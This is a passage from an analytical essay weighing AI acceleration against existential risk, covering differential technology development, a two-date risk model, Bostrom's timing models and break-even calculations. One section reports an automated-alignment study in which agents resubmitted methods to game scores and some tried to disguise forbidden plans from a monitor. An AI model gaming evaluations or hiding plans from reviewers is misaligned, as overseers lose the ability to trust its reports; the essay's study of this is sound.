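In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. He wrote that an imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal. He thought people could still influence how quickly each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first, so he recommended differential technological development. This means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before new weapons. He considered an advance neutral if it helps attackers and defenders equally.

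Mechanize's founders start from nearly the same premise as Bostrom, but they conclude that a company may as well go faster, while he concluded that people should pay attention to the order in which technologies are developed. His principle doesn't determine where AI belongs in that order. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and it could help them with many other dangers.

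In *Differential technology development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues used the idea to advise governments and research funders to advance three kinds of technology early. Sandberg gives examples in a chapter based partly on that paper, also called *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, like the code locks that engineers began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies protect people without changing the dangerous technology, like encryption that a quantum computer can't break. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, like solar power in place of coal. In AI, alignment methods are safety technologies, secure software is a defensive technology, and the specialised systems that Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped for would be substitutes.

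Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead in the right direction. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, added that protective technology shouldn't hand more power to a central authority, which may itself become the danger. Bostrom, by contrast, had named surveillance as a technology worth promoting. Buterin also wants developers to build AI tools rather than the highly autonomous agents that Mechanize wants to make possible. Drago thinks Mechanize already practises differential development in the wrong direction, by hastening full automation before anyone has built competitive tools for workers.

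The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may be too little time to build defences. People could build all the defences they need in fifty years, but AI may match humans in only three years and become superintelligent three years after that. In that case, people would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin first proposed making people who use, sell or develop AI liable for the damage it does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips might run only if several international bodies signed an authorisation each week.

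In *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, Dobler (2026) reports that by November 2026 Buterin thought trying to slow AI was hopeless, and feared that AI safety could end with a few dominating everyone else. If he is right that AI can't be slowed, people can only speed up the defences, and the objection about time becomes much harder to answer.

### Whether anyone can steer so precisely

Differential development works only if people can tell which technologies will reduce risk and can speed those up more than the dangerous ones. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, and they kept that conclusion in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

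Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI than the shields and arrows in Drago's analogy, where nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because many goals are hard to write down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT helpful enough to attract millions of users. Careful graders in training environments also improve both safety and capability.

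The principle still applies when work advances both safety and capabilities, because it can advance one more than the other. A team that studies how to detect lies in existing models may give the labs a few useful ideas, but it adds much less to capabilities than a team that trains larger models.

It is also hard to predict a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer while it is new, when few people know what it will do.

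Sandberg thinks forecasts are more reliable when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves steadily. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. He expects forecasts to be least reliable for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed. A supplier of training environments can predict that they will make a model better at managing long projects, but not which projects users will choose.

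Protective projects do have the advantage of needing only one willing backer. A good vaccine project can go ahead even if forty-nine of fifty funders wrongly reject it, whereas a single misjudgement is enough to cause harm when fifty groups can each release something dangerous.

### A model with two dates

A simple model makes the comparison between safety and danger more exact. Let *Tc* be the date when AI becomes capable of causing an existential catastrophe, and *Ts* the date when people have adequate means of preventing one. Catastrophe threatens if *Ts* comes after *Tc*. Suppose a project brings *Tc* forward by *a* years and *Ts* forward by *b* years. For small changes, its effect is roughly:

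change in risk = f × (a − b)

Here *f* is the probability density of the gap *Ts* − *Tc* at zero. It measures how likely safety and danger are to arrive at almost the same time, which is the only case where a few days would change the outcome.

If *f* is 5 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, safety arrives within six months before or after dangerous capability in about 50 of 1,000 possible futures. If those 50 are spread evenly across that one-year window, bringing danger forward by 15 days makes safety come too late in about two futures where it would have been just in time.

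The rough estimate was that a year of Mechanize's work advances AI by 0.0012 to 0.04 years. If dangerous capability arrives sooner by the same amount and safety doesn't (*b* = 0), the risk that safety will come too late rises by 0.006 percentage points (about 1 in 17,000) in the low case and 0.2 (about 1 in 500) in the high case. The chance of catastrophe rises by less, because people might be lucky even without adequate safety.

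If the project also brings safety forward by 15 days, the high case falls to zero. If it brings safety forward by 30 days, the risk goes down by 0.2 points. Erdil's view that alignment research depends on computing power fits this model when *b* is close to *a*. If useful safety work can begin only once dangerous models are nearly ready, building the models sooner also lets the safety work start sooner, so speed makes little difference. But some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, which makes *b* smaller than *a*.

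For thezvi, the verdict on Mechanize turns on how near superintelligence is. If it is near, he writes, a company would have to do "a highly bespoke job" of advancing everyday uses without advancing the rest. In the model, nearness matters in two ways. A skill that AI gains two weeks early in 2026 may have no effect on a date in 2045, because a shortage of chips or some other obstacle may decide it. The estimate of *f* also depends on how widely the two dates could be spread:

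| Range in which the gap could fall, all values equally likely | *f* | Extra risk if danger arrives 15 days sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years early to 20 years late | 2.5% a year | 0.1 points |
| 10 years early to 10 years late | 5% a year | 0.2 points |
| 2 years early to 2 years late | 25% a year | 1 point |

However, a near date doesn't always make *f* large. Someone who is sure that safety will come decades too late, or decades early, should think two weeks make almost no difference to the risk. Speed matters most to people who expect safety and danger to arrive at about the same time.

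The model leaves out a good deal, including risks such as gradual disempowerment that have no single date on which they become possible. The formula also fails for large changes, so it can't estimate the effect of speeding up the whole industry by several years. A safety method also protects people only if developers use it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

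### Three kinds of company

The numbers below are invented, except the 15 days in the top row, which is the high case for Mechanize. They use an *f* of 5 per cent a year.

| Company | Danger sooner by (*a*) | Safety sooner by (*b*) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells general work environments to labs | 15 days | 5 days | +0.14 points |
| Automates the inspection of ship welds | 0 | 0 | About zero |
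| Automates safety research | 5 days | 15 days | −0.14 points |

A supplier of general work environments helps safety somewhat, because alignment researchers also use better coding agents, but there is reason to think it helps capabilities research more. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that capabilities researchers usually pursue properties that are easy to measure. They can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this by giving it the chance. An agent that speeds up testing and adjusting therefore helps capabilities researchers more.

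A supplier of training environments could speed up safety more by selling ones that reward a model for staying within its permissions, admitting failure and asking before it does something irreversible. Employers want those habits too, so these environments might sell. But to offset the danger from the supplier's other products, they would need to speed up safety by as much as those products speed up danger.

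A company that trains a small model on X-ray images of welds and uses it only to inspect welds can put inspectors out of work without making any general model better. It would pass the test for narrowness. It might also reduce risk slightly if its customers would otherwise have paid for a general agent.

A company that automates safety or defensive work has the best chance of lowering risk, and some investors are looking for such companies. 80,000 Hours mentions a programme that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First set up for defensive acceleration. Cybersecurity is an obvious market. In CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, Buterin argues that AI could prove mathematically that an entire program is secure, which would favour defenders. But a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important.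 Buterin also has a financial stake, since nearly 90 per cent of his wealth is in cryptocurrency. A system that looks for such proofs will also find flaws when the proofs fail, so the company has to report those flaws to the program's owners before attackers learn of them.

### Automating alignment research

There is now some evidence that AI can do useful alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in other models. Public tests can measure all ten, which include deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

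Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five safety tests. The agents could see each other's results before trying again, and they repeated this process for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero, so an agent couldn't win by raising some scores and neglecting another. They also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

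The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with about $150 for a researcher.

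They also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Developers who hope to use each generation of AI to align the next need results like this. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only faults the researchers had thought to look for.

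A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these 39 attempts. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

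So a company that automates safety research can bring *Ts* forward, at least for known faults with good tests, but it is less clear that it can do this faster than others bring *Tc* forward. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could then keep improving but still fall further behind capability.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, training them to produce work that people approve of leaves mainly the errors that people don't notice. The agents may also make the same errors. If three independent checks each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If copies of one model do all three checks and share a blind spot, they may all miss it one time in ten. A lab could then release a dangerous model because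 it wrongly believed that *Ts* had passed. Automated safety research that produced such false confidence would raise the risk, even if most of the individual findings were correct.

The company might also make danger arrive sooner. Chen and colleagues' agents tried to improve results on a test of honesty, and they could do much the same with a test of coding ability. The researchers have published their code. A safety company that sells a general automated researcher to labs has little control over what the labs research with it.

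### When a test becomes a target

Ngo raised this problem before Mechanize existed, in a December 2024 post that thezvi reproduces. He noted that many people in AI safety had come to see automated AI research as a main route to an AI takeover, and had responded by publishing tests of that ability and telling the labs about it. He pointed out that somebody who wanted to automate AI research would do very similar things.

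The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports his concern, although it used tests to make models safer. Once the agents had several good tests of a fault, they usually needed only hours to find a method that improved the scores. Tests of a dangerous skill could similarly speed up the search for ways to improve that skill. A published set of research tasks with automatic graders already provides most of what is needed for a training environment.

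What a test measures therefore matters. A test for lying mostly helps developers who want honest models, but a test of whether a model can run a research project also helps those who want to automate research. Testers can limit the help to automation by publishing the scores and keeping the tasks private, or by giving the tasks to a government institute and not to the labs. But outsiders can't check a secret test, so its results are less convincing as warnings.

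Ngo thinks people can try to influence AI, but only in proportion to how well-grounded their motives are. This is reasonable advice for a founder who is honest with himself, but a funder can't inspect a founder's motives and will learn more from the company's contracts.

### Questions for founders and funders

The answers to these questions should change the estimate of *a*, *b* or *f*.

| Question | Answer that should reassure | Answer that should worry |
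|---|---|---|
| Who trains on the product or its data? | Only the owner of a small, separate model | Labs that train leading general models |
| Which skill does it teach, and would that skill help AI research? | Reading X-rays of welds | Running long software projects alone |
| How soon would a rival do the same work? | Within days, if the work is dangerous | Not for a year, if the work is dangerous |
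| Which safety result will arrive sooner, and who will use it? | A named method that a lab has agreed to adopt | "Better models will help everyone" |
| Who can see the company's tests? | Independent evaluators, with the tasks kept private | Any lab that pays |
| Who checks the safety claims? | People outside the company, using varied methods | Copies of the model under test |
| What would make the company stop? | A public threshold that somebody else measures | Nothing, because the technology is inevitable |

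A funder of safety work, by contrast, should prefer a project that nobody else would start for a year, because funding work that a rival is about to do anyway speeds up safety very little.

Founders who expect superintelligence in 2045 can't prove their forecast now, but they can say what would show it to be wrong. For example, they could promise to stop selling environments that train AI in research skills once independent testers found that AI could complete month-long research projects alone. They would give up nothing by promising this if their forecast were right. A founder who refused would be asking funders to accept the risk of speeding up AI even if superintelligence were near.

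## Weighing existential risk against the benefits of speed

Somebody can believe that building AI faster makes human extinction more likely and still want to do it. A patient with heart disease may choose an operation that could kill them, because the disease will probably kill them later. Supporters of faster AI think humanity is in a similar position, since everyone alive today will otherwise die and advanced AI might cure most of the causes. Their opponents answer that extinction, unlike one patient's death, would also prevent all later generations from being born.

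### Present people and future generations

Bostrom made the best-known argument for caution in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the galaxies around ours could support more than 10²³ people, so each year of delay in settling them loses an enormous number of possible lives. But extinction would lose the whole future, while a technological delay of years or decades would lose only a tiny fraction of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Anyone who wants the largest total of happy lives should therefore accept a very long delay in return for a small cut in the risk.

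Barnett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. He wants faster AI because people alive today would get better medicine and higher incomes sooner, and he doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and that nobody would start a ruinous war for benefits calculated for the distant future.

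Barnett also argues that Bostrom's reasoning suits asteroids better than AI. A large enough asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but would not leave the future empty. If so, the number of lives AI might take is similar to the number it might save. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. He says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during that decade, though at the present death rate the figure would be about 620 million.

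The argument about AI successors depends on whether their lives would be worth anything. Bostrom once warned of "a Disneyland without children", a rich civilisation with nobody conscious in it. Barnett thinks this worry is confused because he sees no reason why only biological brains should produce consciousness or moral value. But he would have to be almost certain he is right for the argument to succeed. If there were an even chance that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, the expected loss from extinction would still be half of 10²³ lives, which is vastly more than eight billion.

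Barnett's doubts about prediction are a better defence, because they are a reason not to do this multiplication at all. He says supporters of delay must show that it would put the world on a permanently better path, not just postpone a world run by AI. This objection is strong against a pause in which nobody learns anything useful, but weaker against a delay that gives researchers time to prevent extinction. Unlike a housing policy, which a later government can reverse, extinction is permanent, so its effects are unusually easy to predict.

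He finds no clear case in history where extra caution before a momentous change turned out to be right, and doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. The historical record is biased, however, because it cannot include a change that killed everyone.

One commenter objected that society finds it harder to adapt when technology changes very quickly. Another suggested speeding up scientific systems such as AlphaFold while slowing language models, to get many of the medical benefits without most of the danger.

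Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for health than general agents that can replace workers. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, he wrote, because they also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. This example is good evidence that medicine needs a broad economy, but not that one system must be able to do every job in it. Many specialised systems of the sort Drexler described might do those jobs instead. Barnett also wrote that the usefulness of general agents is exactly what makes them risky, which amounts to admitting that the danger can't be removed from the product his company is trying to make possible.

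### A century's delay

During the 2025 argument over Mechanize, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, wrote that he would not personally accept a 100-year wait to cut the risk that AI is "ultimately bad for the world" from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider the wait if it made the risk a hundred times smaller, but he didn't think the world faced this choice. He had also said that he "selfishly" wanted AI to benefit himself, his friends and his family, and that ten years might make a big difference to his older relatives.

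This upset some people on the forum, where many consider it a core value to give everyone's welfare equal weight, no matter where or when they live. One commenter replied that almost nobody there thinks people should love strangers as much as their own families. Another argued that some jobs require impartiality anyway. This commenter said that a politician should not give extra weight to a law's effect on her own mother, and that people who work on AI impose risks on others who haven't agreed to them.

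Sevilla's main defender pointed out that nothing Epoch AI does could help his relatives without helping everybody else alive. In this view, Sevilla was really favoring present people over future ones, like a politician who wants a better world for her children. That is mostly right, but present people have different interests. As one critic noted, people over about 50 have more reason to gamble on early AI than children do, so someone who speeds up AI for his parents' sake may be risking the lives of other people's children.

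If only people alive today count, Sevilla's refusal to wait a century is easy to justify. His 15 per cent covers more than extinction, but if it is treated as the risk of extinction alone, going ahead gives living people an 85 per cent chance of benefiting, while waiting a century gives nearly all of them no chance. By the same reasoning, even a hundredfold cut in the risk wouldn't justify the wait, because nearly all of them would still die before it ended. Sevilla is willing to consider waiting for a cut that large, which suggests that he gives later generations some weight.

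### Bostrom's model of timing

In 2026 Bostrom worked out what follows if only existing people count. He didn't claim that this is the right moral view, and said in an online discussion that it might be one component of a better one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

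(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1 per cent. The limit is so high because a successful launch makes life 35 times as long, while the alternative is certain death within decades. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 that people would otherwise have left, the limit would fall to 33.3 per cent. If all 60 of those years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 66.7 per cent.

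A critic observed that killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years would pass the same test, because it would raise life expectancy. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows which risks raise life expectancy, not which are acceptable, and that it leaves out fairness between people.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. In Bostrom's next model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch, a constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live, while safety research steadily lowers the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 points, but the 2.5 per cent of people who die that year lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. Because the gain and loss are almost equal, the best delay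 is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points, the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. The table gives the best delay in three cases, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Risk 20%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling by 1% a year |
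|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | No delay |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of waiting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | No delay | 6.7 years | No delay |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The delays are long mainly when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. Discounting the future lengthens them, because the centuries AI might add to people's lives then count for less than the decades they already expect to live.

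The assumed death rate matters at least as much as these refinements. In Bostrom's model of length of life, it pays to wait until the risk falls to:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here *m₀* is the death rate before the launch, *m₁* the rate after it, and *r* the speed at which research lowers the risk. With 2.5 per cent for *m₀* and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *p* is 18.6 per cent. But only about 0.76 per cent of the world's people die each year, because most are fairly young and deaths come mainly in old age. At that rate, *p* is about 6 per cent, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20 per cent grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives a reasonable average lifespan but greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

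Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. In one version of his model, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before using it widely.

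This part of the paper is the most favourable to Mechanize, whose environments could help with the first stage. But the second stage requires someone to be able to pause, and Bostrom notes that any lab's lead over its rivals is only a few months. He also thinks a small change in the length of the pause probably matters more than an equal change in the system's arrival date. He doesn't recommend a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries.

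A reader on LessWrong found a more serious gap: Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is. He accepts that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The shorter delays therefore depend on medicine advancing little without superintelligence, an assumption for which the paper gives little argument.

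### How much risk higher incomes can justify

Most of what Mechanize promises is a richer economy, and longer life would come later, if at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI system that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but might end humanity. Jones, an economist at Stanford, finds that society should continue as long as:

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

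He measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 each, and economists commonly value a year of life at about $250,000, so the multiple is about 6. Growth of 10 per cent then justifies a yearly risk of up to about 1.7 per cent.

As in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model, richer people will give up more for safety, so the multiple rises with income. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones calls γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's income raises their wellbeing by the same amount however rich they are. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing cannot rise above a certain level, however much income grows.

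With a yearly risk of 1 per cent and γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should never start using the AI at either value of γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk well enough to tell 1 per cent from 2.

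With γ at 2 or more, even infinite consumption can't justify a large risk. Longer life can, because the years gained are the same kind of good as the years lost to extinction. Barnett and Sevilla therefore have a stronger case when they argue from medicine than from growth or product variety. Poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and could reasonably accept more risk, provided they receive a share of that growth.

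Models like this are easy to get wrong. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to study pauses, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### A break-even figure

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, which comes to 62 million a year out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived. Bringing it forward by a year would then save 62 million people, while each percentage point of added extinction risk would cost 82 million lives on average. The two are equal at:

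62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 per cent

Accelerating AI by a year therefore saves more present lives than it loses only if it adds less than about 0.76 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Barnett's two examples are consistent with this limit, since he accepted a delay that removed ten points of risk in a year and rejected one that removed 0.1 points per year. The high estimate for Mechanize is an acceleration of 15 days, which would save about 2.5 million lives and reduce the limit to 0.03 points.

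This limit is far below Bostrom's 97 per cent because it compares launching AI now with launching it a year later, while his figure compares AI now with never having it. Assuming very long lives doesn't raise the limit, because if everyone who reaches the new era lives for 1,400 years, each person saved from illness gains those years but each person killed by a failed launch loses them.

The figure depends on strong assumptions. Each row after the first changes one of them.

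| Assumption | Most added risk that a year's acceleration can justify |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death, all present lives count equally and nobody else counts | 0.76 points |
| AI prevents a quarter of deaths | 0.19 points |
| Preventing a death adds 20 years of life, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.38 points |
| Causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one | 0.38 points |
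| 100 billion future people count as much as present ones | 0.06 points |

AI is unlikely to prevent every death at first, because new treatments need trials and must then reach billions of people. It may never prevent some accidents and murders. Counting years instead of lives lowers the limit if AI cures diseases without curing ageing, since many of the people it saves will be old. Higher incomes would raise the limit. In Jones's model, if γ is 2, a lasting 10 per cent rise in income justifies about another 1.7 percentage points of risk for an average American today, but only 0.8 points once incomes have doubled.

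Commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. One compared a factory that gives people cancer with a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure. The factory harms its victims, but the scientist only fails to help. A supporter of acceleration replied that a government that blocks medical progress is more like somebody who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. That is a fair point against a ban, but it doesn't apply to a founder deciding whether to speed AI up. A founder who chooses not to start Mechanize is like the scientist who retires, while one who starts it may be adding to the danger.

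Counting future people changes the result most. If 10²³ of them count, the 62 million lives saved by a year's acceleration justify almost no added risk. But faster AI might also protect those future people by shortening the time humanity is exposed to other dangers. On Ord's estimates, those dangers add at most 0.035 percentage points of risk a year, so even someone who cares mainly about the distant future could accept an added risk below that figure. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, likewise found that humanity might rationally accept a total risk from AI of a few per cent, once another year of safety research would remove less risk than the other dangers add. Binder also warned that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than humanity as a whole.

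The moral disagreement therefore affects the decision less often than one might expect from the figure of 10²³. If accelerating AI by a year adds more than 0.76 percentage points of risk, the harm outweighs the benefits even when only present people count and AI prevents every death, unless higher incomes make up the difference. If it adds less than 0.035 points, the benefits may outweigh the harm even when future generations matter most. The answer depends on how much future people count only when the added risk is between those figures. With an illustrative *f* of 5 per cent a year, the two-date model gives an added risk of up to five points if safety work gains no time, while Barnett believes that delay would hardly lower the risk.
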